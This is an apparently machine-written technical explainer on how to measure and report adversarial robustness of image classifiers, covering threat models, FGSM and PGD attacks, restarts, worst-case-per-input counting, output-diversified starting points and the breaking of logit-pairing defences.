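# Reporting adversarial robustness evaluations: attack choice, restarts and logit analysis

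## What does a robust accuracy figure measure?

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make the classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network and sample they tested, they found a nearby image that the network misclassified, though a person could hardly tell it from the original. Random noise causes far fewer errors. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 51% of digits were still classified correctly under noise heavy enough to make them hardly readable, compared with none under much fainter adversarial changes.

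Robust accuracy is the usual summary of how well a classifier withstands such changes. It is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right after a given attack, a procedure that searches for adversarial examples. Accuracy on unaltered inputs is called clean accuracy. Robust accuracy depends on both the attack and the classifier, and readers cannot tell from the figure alone how much each contributes.

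### The threat model

A fair attack on a classifier first requires a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The goal may be any misclassification at all, or, in a targeted attack, one chosen wrong class. The capability is usually a limit on distance: the attacker may replace an image x by any x′ that lies within a perturbation budget ε of it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three distances in common use:

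- L0 counts the pixels that differ between x and x′.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, √(Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²), which stays small when many pixels change a little.
- L∞ is the largest single change, maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, so every pixel may move at once, each by up to ε.

Readers can interpret a perturbation budget only if they know its norm and pixel scale. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual L∞ budget is 8 levels out of 255. Papers write this as 8 when pixel values run from 0 to 255, and as 8/255 or roughly 0.031 when they run from 0 to 1.

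A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs. White-box evaluation is the norm in this literature because a defence should not depend on its workings staying secret.

Real attackers do not confine themselves to a small L∞ ball, and Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded model highly limited. They defend it on the grounds that it makes claims precise enough to refute, and that a network that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. But high robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 is no evidence of robustness to rotations, stickers or blur.

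### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K raw scores, the logits z₁, …, z_K, and the classifier picks the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If y is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of its probability:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

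Suppose a classifier gives three classes logits of 5, 3 and 0, and the first class is correct. The probabilities are then about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, and the loss is 0.13. The logit margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, is 2. The margin is negative exactly when the classifier misclassifies the input.

Cross-entropy tracks error only loosely. If the loss on an example is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. If the loss is above log K, where K is the number of classes, the correct class has less than an equal share, so another class must have more and the prediction is wrong. Between these thresholds, the prediction may be right or wrong. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) uses the upper threshold, about 2.30 for ten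 classes, to mark the point above which an attack is certain to have succeeded. Attacks still maximize the loss because an error count provides no useful gradient.

### Attacks as maximisation

Write B(x) for the set of inputs that the threat model allows around x. An input is robust if no x′ in B(x) makes the margin negative, and the true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which this holds. The corresponding quantity for the loss is

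average over (x, y) of max over x′ ∈ B(x) of L(x′, y)

The inner maximum is hard to find because an image has thousands of pixel values and the loss of a deep network is not a concave function of them, so gradient ascent is not guaranteed to reach it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took the cheapest way out and treated the loss near x as linear: L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(x, y). If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the right-hand side is largest when every entry has size ε and the sign of the matching entry of the gradient. This gives the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

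x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large effect. The method is exact for logistic regression. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a logistic regression classifier separating 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The method is only approximate for a deep network, where a single long step can miss adversarial inputs that a more careful search would find.

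Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many short steps and measures the slope afresh at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It begins at a random point x₀ in B(x) and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. Under an L∞ budget, Proj clips each pixel to within ε of its original value, and then to the valid pixel range. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that other norms need a different direction of steepest ascent. For L2, it is the gradient scaled to length one.

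A PGD result depends on the loss, step size, number of steps and starting point, and small differences in these settings can matter. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network using seven PGD steps of size 2 with ε = 8. Each pixel can then vary within a range 16 levels wide, but seven steps move it at most 14 levels, so a pixel that starts at one edge cannot reach the other. Their strongest evaluation used twenty steps.

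Adversarial training includes the same maximisation in the training objective. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem whose solution is the weights θ that minimise the average, over the data, of max over x′ ∈ B(x) of L(θ, x′, y). In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current network on each batch of images, replaces them with the perturbed versions, and makes an ordinary weight update. The resulting robustness depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets, a network trained on FGSM overfits to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and has no robustness against PGD.

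### Upper and lower bounds

Mądry and colleagues ran several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network, always with ε = 8. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

(Some papers give attack success rates instead, and these need a denominator. With 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy, the attack has "succeeded" on 54.2% of inputs if the count includes those that the network got wrong to begin with, and on 47.5% of the remainder if it does not. As Carlini and colleagues note, papers differ on this.)

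The three robust figures do not conflict, because success and failure carry different weight as evidence. An adversarial example is a proof: anyone can feed it to the network and watch it fail. A search that comes back empty proves nothing, since a better search might have found something. The inputs that an attack fools are therefore a subset of the inputs that some allowed perturbation would fool, and so

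true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

Every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Mosbach and colleagues warn that the bound can be arbitrarily loose. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call this gap obscurity and define it as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that a particular attack attains. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them, scored 75% under its original evaluation, while adversarial training scored 47%. Under a stronger attack, PixelDefend fell below 10% and adversarial training stayed near 47%.

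Two defences with nearly the same published robust accuracy can score very differently under the same attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested dozens of published networks with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. One CIFAR-10 network, by Qin and colleagues, had a published robust accuracy of 52.81%; another, by Xiao and colleagues, had 52.4% at an almost identical perturbation budget. Under AutoAttack, the first scored 52.84% and the second 18.50%. The first network's published figure came from a PGD variant with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which left little room for AutoAttack to lower it. The second network keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes in the input therefore make its predictions jump, so its gradients are useless to an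 attacker (gradient masking) even though many adversarial inputs exist.

A certificate for an input is a proof that no point in B(x) changes the classification, so the share of test inputs with a certificate is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) compute such certificates in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Their networks consist of linear operations and units that output max(v, 0), so each unit either outputs 0 or passes its input through. They first work out which units cannot switch state anywhere in B(x), and give each of the others a 0-or-1 variable that represents its state. The search for an allowed x′ on which another class scores highest then becomes a set of linear constraints with some integer variables, and a solver either finds such an x′ or proves that none exists. For one MNIST classifier with ε = 0.1,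 they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of samples and a certificate for all the others. The upper and lower bounds were therefore equal, and the robust accuracy on those samples was exactly 95.62%.

More often, a gap remains between the lower and upper bounds. A complete verifier may run out of time, and faster, incomplete verifiers check a larger set of outputs than the network can produce, so they fail to certify some robust inputs. Croce and Hein cite an MNIST network with a verified lower bound of 93.32% at ε = 0.3. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, which leaves 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. A gap this narrow is unusual, and this network had been trained with certification in mind. Mosbach and colleagues observed in 2018 that lower bounds are usually too small to be useful without such training, and that the methods did not yet scale to ImageNet, a much larger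 set of photographs. Most networks in this literature have only an upper bound.

Either bound applies only to the inputs tested. Mosbach and colleagues evaluated on 1,000 randomly drawn images, as Croce and Hein did for ImageNet. If the true robust accuracy is near 50%, a sample of that size gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

### Counting the worst case for each input

Evaluators usually run more than one attack, and there are two ways to combine the results. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the network is right on the output of attack a for input x, and 0 if it is wrong. The worst case per input is

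mean over x of min over a of c(a, x)

and the result of the best single attack is

min over a of mean over x of c(a, x)

Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, rather than reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack. The first figure can never exceed the second, and it may be much lower. Suppose a model classifies four images correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on images 1 and 2, and attack B fools it on images 2 and 3. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, but the model classifies only image 4 correctly under both, so the recommended figure is 25%.

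| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |
| Attack B | right | wrong | wrong | right | 50% |
| Worst case per input | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 25% |

The best single attack gives a robust accuracy of 50%. But an attacker with both attacks can try each one on every image, and only image 4 survives both, so the joint figure is 25%. The two separate figures do not determine the joint one. If B had fooled images 1 and 2, the joint figure would be 50%, and if it had fooled images 3 and 4, the joint figure would be zero. An evaluator therefore has to record which inputs each attack fooled. All the attacks also have to respect the same threat model. Repeated runs of one attack from different starting points combine by the same rule.

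The gap between the strongest single attack and the joint count varies by network. On the network of Xiao and colleagues, the four parts of AutoAttack left accuracies of 79.28%, 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44%. The joint count, which takes the worst case for each input, was 18.50%, almost two points below the strongest single attack. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the strongest single attack gave 44.28% and the joint count 44.04%. Carlini and colleagues expect the difference to be small in most cases, but they prefer the joint count, partly because it rules out comparisons in which one defence looks better under one attack and its rival looks better under another.

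### Why reporting became an issue

This matters because published upper bounds were often loose before 2020. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner designed three new attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. They found that seven depended on gradients that were useless to an attacker, and they broke six of these completely and one partially. Adversarial training was among the defences that withstood their attacks.

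They also pointed to an asymmetry that makes such errors easy to make. One successful attack breaks a defence, but the defence's designer has to argue that no attack can succeed, and does so by reporting attacks that failed. Those attacks may have failed because the defence works or because the step size was badly chosen.

Carlini and colleagues published their advice, with a checklist, in 2019, when most designers were already testing against attacks built for their own defence. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they took from recent leading conferences, even though nearly all had been tested this way. They needed no new techniques, and concluded that the problem was how people evaluated defences. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 deterministic networks the same year and found lower robust accuracy than published for all but one, by more than ten percentage points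 for 13.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a persistent cycle in which defences are proposed and then broken. According to the paper, adversarial training is robust in practice, but it lowers clean accuracy, scales poorly to large models and gives no protection outside the threat model used in training.

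## Why does restarting an attack find more errors?

A single PGD run climbs to a nearby local maximum of the loss and stays there, even if the allowed set contains a higher one. A restart is a complete new run on the same input from another starting point, usually drawn uniformly at random from B(x). The input counts as robust only if every run fails.

### Local maxima

Even with a linear classifier, the loss can have more than one local maximum. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) gives an example with a single input number, three classes and linear logits. Class 0 is correct, and the attack maximises the margin loss, max(z₁, z₂) − z₀, which is the logit margin with its sign reversed. The loss is V-shaped because z₁ − z₀ grows as the input moves right and z₂ − z₀ grows as it moves left, so there is a peak at each end of the allowed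 interval. The classifier makes an error at the left peak, where z₂ exceeds z₀, but not at the right peak, where z₁ stays slightly below z₀.

A run that starts in the left half succeeds, but one that starts in the right half climbs to the right end and fails. More steps cannot help it because it is already at its peak. If a run is equally likely to start in either half, it succeeds half the time, and at least one of two runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. If fewer starting points led to the error, so that each run succeeded only about 13% of the time, at least one of two runs would succeed about 25% of the time.

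Gowal and colleagues then drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an error existed, two runs of PGD found it 96.16% of the time. The rate fell to 92.39% when the attacker could reach only one of the two wrong classes. With more classes, PGD again did worse when fewer wrong classes were within reach. Good classifiers leave few wrong classes within reach, so a single run is most likely to miss errors in those classifiers.

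### Do different starts reach the same loss?

Mądry and colleagues gave a reason to expect little from restarts. For each of five examples from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they started PGD from 100,000 random points and ran it until the loss levelled off. The maxima were distinct, lying about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, with lower loss between them. But the final loss values clustered tightly, without outliers, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would find much better maxima than PGD, though they accepted that isolated higher ones might exist.

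Similar loss values do not guarantee the same prediction. If the losses cluster near the decision boundary, a small difference decides whether the network errs. Five examples are also too few to rule out exceptions. If one image in ten had a rare and much higher maximum, a random sample of five would miss all such images 59% of the time. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, 20 runs of 40-step PGD reduced accuracy to 90.4%, compared with 93.2% after one run. The starting point therefore decided the outcome for at least a few per cent of images.

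Other training methods can produce much less regular loss surfaces. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD 10,000 times on single MNIST images against a network trained with clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of different clean images. For some images, only runs from a good starting point reached a loss high enough to guarantee an error. The finding of Mądry and colleagues comes from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so an evaluator cannot assume that it holds for a new defence.

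### The restart curve

Fix the network, the attack and the rule for drawing starting points, and let pᵢ be the probability that one run fools the network on input i. If the starting points are independent, all R runs fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴿ. Let N be the number of test inputs and C the set of those that the network classifies correctly before any attack. Then

expected robust accuracy after R runs = (1/N) · Σ over i in C of (1 − pᵢ)ᴿ

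R counts every run, including the first. Inputs outside C add nothing to the sum but still count in N. The formula assumes that the network always gives the same output for the same input. If the network is randomised, pᵢ also reflects that randomness.

Suppose a network classifies all of 1,000 clean images correctly. No run of the attack can fool it on 500 of them, 400 are easy to attack, 60 are harder and 40 are very hard. The table gives the expected number of images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack.

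| Images | p | R = 1 | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 400 | 0.9 | 40 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 54 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 0.005 | 39.8 | 38.0 | 24.2 | 0.3 |
| Robust accuracy | | 63.4% | 55.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |

The attack succeeds on easy images almost immediately, but measured accuracy keeps dropping for a long time as the attack succeeds on harder ones. This makes it difficult to judge when to stop. After 100 runs, ten more would lower accuracy by only about 0.12 points on average, and a plot of the results would look flat. Yet 2.4 points of the measured accuracy would still come from images on which the attack can succeed.

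Two networks with similar accuracy after one run can differ after more runs, although they need not. If all 1,000 images had p = 0.366, one run would again leave 63.4% correctly classified, but ten would leave about 1%. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which compares two designs of attention layer, three random restarts raised attack success but did not change which design was more vulnerable.

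The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts by language models at a problem, or repeated attempts to jailbreak them. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of failing every attempt shrinks exponentially for each problem, but the average over problems shrinks more slowly, as a power law, when enough of them have a tiny chance of success per attempt. For restarts, suppose the share of inputs with p between zero and t is proportional to tᵇ when t is small. The share of vulnerable inputs that R runs miss then shrinks roughly as R⁻ᵇ. If b = ½, halving the number of missed errors takes four times as many runs.

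The curve levels off at the share of inputs with p = 0, which may be higher than the true robust accuracy. An input has p = 0 if it is robust or if it has adversarial versions that this attack never reaches from any start. Gowal and colleagues saw ordinary PGD stagnate on four CIFAR-10 networks as they added restarts, while an attack with a different loss found more errors with the same amount of computation. They took this as a sign that, for some images, a random start rarely leads to an error.

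The curve also assumes that the evaluator takes the worst case for each image across runs. In the worked example, this gives a joint accuracy of 55.9%, while the lowest accuracy from any one of the ten runs would be around 62.4%.

Measuring accuracy only on the highest-loss output for each image can miss errors that other runs found. SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for a Python library of attacks, computes accuracy across several PGD runs and also shows how to select the outputs with the highest cross-entropy loss. Suppose one run gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 and three other classes 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. Another run gives the correct class 0.4 and a single wrong class 0.6. The first output has the higher loss, 1.20 against 0.92, but only the second is misclassified.

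### What a row of failures allows

If R runs in a row fail on an image, its p is probably small, but it need not be zero. The largest p that would still produce R failures at least 5% of the time solves (1 − p)ᴿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives R · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So at 95% confidence

p ≤ about 3/R

After 20 failed attempts, p could still be as high as about 0.14, and after 100, about 0.03. An image with p = 0.03 is still unsafe, because an attacker who makes another 100 attempts will fool the network on it 95% of the time.

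The bound applies to one image and one configuration of the attack. Changing the loss or step size can change p, so the failed runs don't bound p for the new configuration.

### More steps or more starts?

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, so it costs two queries. R runs of K steps therefore cost 2KR queries per image, and an evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between longer runs and more of them. Let p(K) be the chance that a run of K steps succeeds on some image. With T steps to spend, the chance that every run fails is

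(1 − p(K))^(T/K)

An attack with a fixed total number of steps can be split into independent runs of K steps, each with probability p(K) of success. When p(K) is small, the chance that every run fails is lowest where p(K)/K is highest. Doubling the length of the runs then helps only if it more than doubles the chance of success per run.

Suppose a 20-step attack run succeeds with probability 0.1 and the budget is 200 steps. Ten such runs have a 65% chance of at least one success. Five 40-step runs are worse, at 56%, if each succeeds with probability 0.15, but better, at 76%, if each succeeds with probability 0.25. The best run length can differ from image to image within one test set.

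Mądry and colleagues varied both numbers on their adversarially trained MNIST network, with ε = 0.3:

| Steps per run | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Longer runs and additional starts both found more errors, but each setting used a different total number of steps. Twenty runs of 40 steps found more errors than one run of 100 steps while using eight times as many steps, so the table cannot show whether longer runs or more starts work better for the same total number of steps.

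Extra steps sometimes achieve nothing because the attack is stuck in a loop. In L∞ PGD with a fixed step size, the next point depends only on the current one, so a run that returns to a point it has already visited will repeat the same loop forever. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, looked for such loops on 12 robust networks, with a limit of 1,000 steps and a step size of ε/4. On one ImageNet network, when PGD could change an image enough to fool the network, it typically did so within three steps. On the other images, the run entered a loop after 91 steps on average, so the remaining steps, roughly 900, could not find an error. On two CIFAR-100 networks, however, loops rarely appeared within 1,000 steps.

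Stopping an attack when it starts to loop leaves steps for new starts. Doldo and colleagues tested this on seven CIFAR networks with a limit of 500 steps per image, restarting from a new, uniformly random point whenever they detected a loop. On four of these networks, loops formed after roughly 35 to 45 steps, which left room for about a dozen starts. The extra starts found few additional errors on these four networks, lowering accuracy by only 0.25 to 0.34 points compared with stopping at the first loop.

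Restarts cannot make up for runs that are too short. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of steps while keeping five starts for each of two step sizes. They trained a linear classifier on each of 42 pretrained image encoders and attacked 994 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet with an L2 budget of 0.25. They measured survival, the share of initially correct images on which the correct class still outscored the class that had been its closest rival on the clean image.

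Survival on the ViT-B/16 encoder was 60.1% with 10 steps and 8.4% with 200. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 points, but 17 of the 42 encoders lost at least 20. The longer attack took 41.03 GPU-hours instead of 2.15. These encoders had ordinary pretraining rather than adversarial training, so the size of the drop may not carry over to robust networks. The drop still shows that five starts can give consistent results that are badly wrong.

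Survival after 10 steps did not predict which encoders would collapse (rank correlation −0.006). Huang and colleagues found that logit margins predicted collapse better. They measured how much further 10-step PGD lowered the margin than a single step did, and divided this by the drop predicted from the gradient at the clean image. Across encoders, the median of this ratio had a rank correlation of +0.811 with later collapse, and still +0.717 when the 10-step attack used one start per step size. A large gap between the one-step and 10-step margins therefore suggests that 10 steps may be too few.

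Gowal and colleagues say the best trade-off is unclear when computation is limited. Their rule of thumb is to tune the optimiser, loss and step size with one run, then add as many restarts as the remaining computation allows. Results from Huang and colleagues suggest also checking the number of steps during tuning.

Evaluators can also save queries by stopping attacks on an image once one succeeds. In the worked example, ten rounds would then need about 6,200 single-image runs instead of 10,000. But 5,000 of the 6,200 would go to the 500 images that the attack can't break from any starting point.

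### Output-diversified initialisation

Random pixel noise is a poor way to vary the starting point if the network hardly reacts to it, and adversarial training teaches a network to react as little as possible. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, therefore spread the starting points out in logit space. Each restart works as follows:

1. Draw a random point x₀ from B(x), as usual.
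2. Draw a random direction w, with one number between −1 and 1 for each class.
3. Move the input so that its logits f(x) shift along w. This means repeating xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓ(w · f(xₜ)))), normally for two steps of size η = ε.
4. Run PGD, or another attack, from the point reached.

If w = (−0.6, 0.9, 0.2), for example, the preliminary steps tend to lower the first class's logit and raise the second's. The next restart draws a new w, which may raise the third class's logit most. The direction need not point towards an error, since it only serves to vary the attack's starting point.

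Tashiro and colleagues measured the effect on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using ten starts for each of 100 images. The logits at two starting points were 0.376 apart on average with uniform noise and 6.406 apart with the new method. The average cosine similarity between the gradients at different starts fell from 0.900 to 0.672, where 1 would mean identical directions. With uniform starts, PGD had therefore been moving in nearly the same direction each time.

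They then attacked six published defences on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with ε = 8/255, the margin loss and 20 PGD steps of size 2/255. The table shows each defence's accuracy under attack.

| Defence | One run | 20 uniform starts | 20 output-diversified starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised adversarial training | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% |
| Robust self-training | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% |
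| Feature scattering | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% |
| Metric learning | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% |
| YOPO | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% |
| Free adversarial training | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% |

The new starts lowered accuracy by 0.84 to 16.97 points compared with the same number of uniform starts. They also changed the ranking of the defenses. Robust self-training moved ahead of unsupervised adversarial training, and feature scattering fell from third place to last. The comparison is slightly unequal because the preliminary steps add 10% to the computation in each run, but 10% more uniform starts would have done little to close these gaps.

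The benefit of diversified starts depends on using several restarts. In a separate test on the paper's own adversarially trained network, a single diversified run found fewer errors than a single uniform run, and the diversified attack did better only after more runs. A random direction in logit space is often a bad one, so the method gives up some success on the first run to get more varied starting points across later runs.

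A small attack can match a very large one if its starting points are varied enough. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 20 runs from diversified starts reduced accuracy to 44.32%, using 440 steps per image in total. The tuned PGD of Gowal and colleagues had reduced it to 44.51% with 180 runs of 1,000 steps, about 400 times as many steps. Diversified starts barely helped on the corresponding MNIST network, where 20 runs reduced accuracy to 90.06%, compared with 90.31% for uniform starts.

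The gain may be larger on CIFAR-10 because robust networks for it are nearly linear around test images. If the gradient hardly changes across the allowed set, uniform starts all lead PGD toward the same wrong class, and a deliberate push in logit space is needed to direct it toward another. Gowal and colleagues compared the gradients of the logits at 100 points around each of ten test images, and found that robust CIFAR-10 networks were almost linear there, while the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was not. This casts doubt on the later explanation by Tashiro and colleagues, who suggest that the gain is larger because CIFAR-10 networks are more non-linear, so that variety in pixels does not translate into variety in logits.

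The preliminary steps also need useful gradients. When Tashiro and colleagues combined their starts with an L2 attack on the same MNIST network, the attack needed slightly larger perturbations than with ordinary random starts. They suspected that gradient masking was the cause.

### Learning where to start

Independent restarts don't use information from earlier runs. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, attacked 11 defences with 50 output-diversified restarts and recorded which directions w led to errors. The successful directions had a bias that differed between defences. On some networks they lowered the correct class's logit, as expected, but on others they raised it, which Liu and colleagues again said might be due to gradient masking.

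Liu and colleagues' method therefore uses random directions only in the first round. It then adds up the successful directions class by class. In later draws, the entries for the correct class and one other randomly chosen class follow the signs of those totals, while the remaining entries stay random. With five runs of 30 attack steps, these learned starts beat random directions on all 11 defences, by 0.10 to 0.39 points on eight and 0.76 to 2.51 points on the other three. When Liu and colleagues reversed the learned directions, the attack did worse than with random ones on every defence.

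Most of the improvement over ordinary PGD comes from choosing starting points by moving in logit space, and learning which directions to move in adds little. Against a model trained with feature scattering, five runs of 100 attack steps reduced accuracy to 52.98% with uniform starts, 38.56% with random directions in logit space, and 37.92% with learned directions.

Liu and colleagues also stop attacking images that seem unlikely to yield an error. Before each new round, they rank the images by loss and drop those with the lowest, starting with none and eventually dropping 97%. The resulting accuracy is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy because dropped images count as robust. But the 3/R bound no longer holds if R is the nominal number of restarts, since many of the images counted as robust went through only a few.

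Other attacks adapt the distance of the starting point rather than its direction. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. Each restart begins at a random point whose distance from the original input is half the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far, so restarts begin closer to the input as the attack finds smaller perturbations.

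Researchers still study starting points, partly because they also matter during training. Mądry and colleagues saw no need for several restarts per training batch, since each image gets a new random start each time it is used. Some training methods save computation by taking only one attack step, which leaves little chance to recover from a bad start. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) reviews several remedies: generating the starting perturbation with a second network, reusing one from an earlier pass through the data, or using a small set of perturbations for all images.

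A hard-label attacker, who sees only the predicted class, has no gradient to correct a poor first direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) argues that uniform noise is a bad starting direction because, on average, it has no alignment with the direction the attack needs. The paper favours patterns built from selected image frequencies, but finds that no single kind of start is best against every defence, adversarial training included. Its attack therefore tests several candidate directions on each image and starts with the one that changes the predicted class soonest.

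## How far have restarts lowered published results?

Restarts have lowered some published accuracies by tens of percentage points and others by less than one. The clearest large drops come from logit pairing, a group of defences that looked strong in early 2018 but largely failed under stronger attacks later that year. Restarts account for only part of those drops, and on some datasets less than half. The rest came from better choices of step size and number of steps.

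### What logit pairing does

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give a clean image and its perturbed version the same label, but gives it no signal that the two are versions of one picture. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty that supplies this signal. For two images x and x′ with logits f(x) and f(x′), the penalty is λ · D(f(x), f(x′)), where D measures how far apart the logits are and λ sets the penalty's weight. They tried two kinds of pair, and a related penalty without pairs:

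- Adversarial logit pairing compares each clean image with its own adversarial version. For a batch of m images, the trainer minimises J + (λ/m) · Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ)), where J is the adversarial training loss and x̃ᵢ is the perturbed version of xᵢ.
- Clean logit pairing splits a batch of clean images into random pairs, usually from different classes, and adds λ times the average of D over the pairs to the ordinary training loss.
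- Logit squeezing penalises the size of each image's logit vector.

Kannan and colleagues first used clean pairing as a control experiment, to show how much of the benefit came from the penalty alone. It worked so well that they suspected the network was just learning smaller logits and becoming less overconfident, and they tried squeezing to test this. Both methods needed random noise on the training images for their best results. They were appealing because they add almost no training time, whereas adversarial training with a k-step attack takes roughly k times as long as ordinary training. But neither method trains on adversarial examples, so the training objective does not depend on the worst point in B(x).

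On ImageNet with ε = 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy for adversarial logit pairing, compared with 3.9% for their own adversarial training and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, they reported 96.4% for adversarial logit pairing, 93.2% for adversarial training and 86.4% for logit squeezing.

These figures came from short attacks. The MNIST attack took 40 steps from one random start. The ImageNet figure was the lowest accuracy across eight attacks, but none took more than ten steps, and no step exceeded 2/255. A pixel could therefore move at most 20 intensity levels, although the allowed range was up to 32 levels wide.

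Adding random noise to the training images, with no penalty, raised accuracy under PGD on MNIST from almost zero to around 25%. Kannan and colleagues took this as a hint that other simple changes to training might improve robustness. The result might have raised suspicion, because a weak attack would explain it equally well.

### A longer attack on ImageNet

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first used the evaluation code released with it and found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, targeting a random wrong class for each image.

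Engstrom and colleagues' targeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.6%. The network gave the attacker's chosen class on 98.6% of images and a different wrong class on 0.8%. An untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong class, lowered accuracy to 0.1%. The paper does not report using restarts, so these drops are evidence about the length of the search rather than the number of starting points.

They also plotted the loss around test images and found that pairing sometimes made it bumpier and lower near the image. PGD generally needed more steps against the paired network than against an ordinary one, but at the full budget both networks had roughly 0% accuracy.

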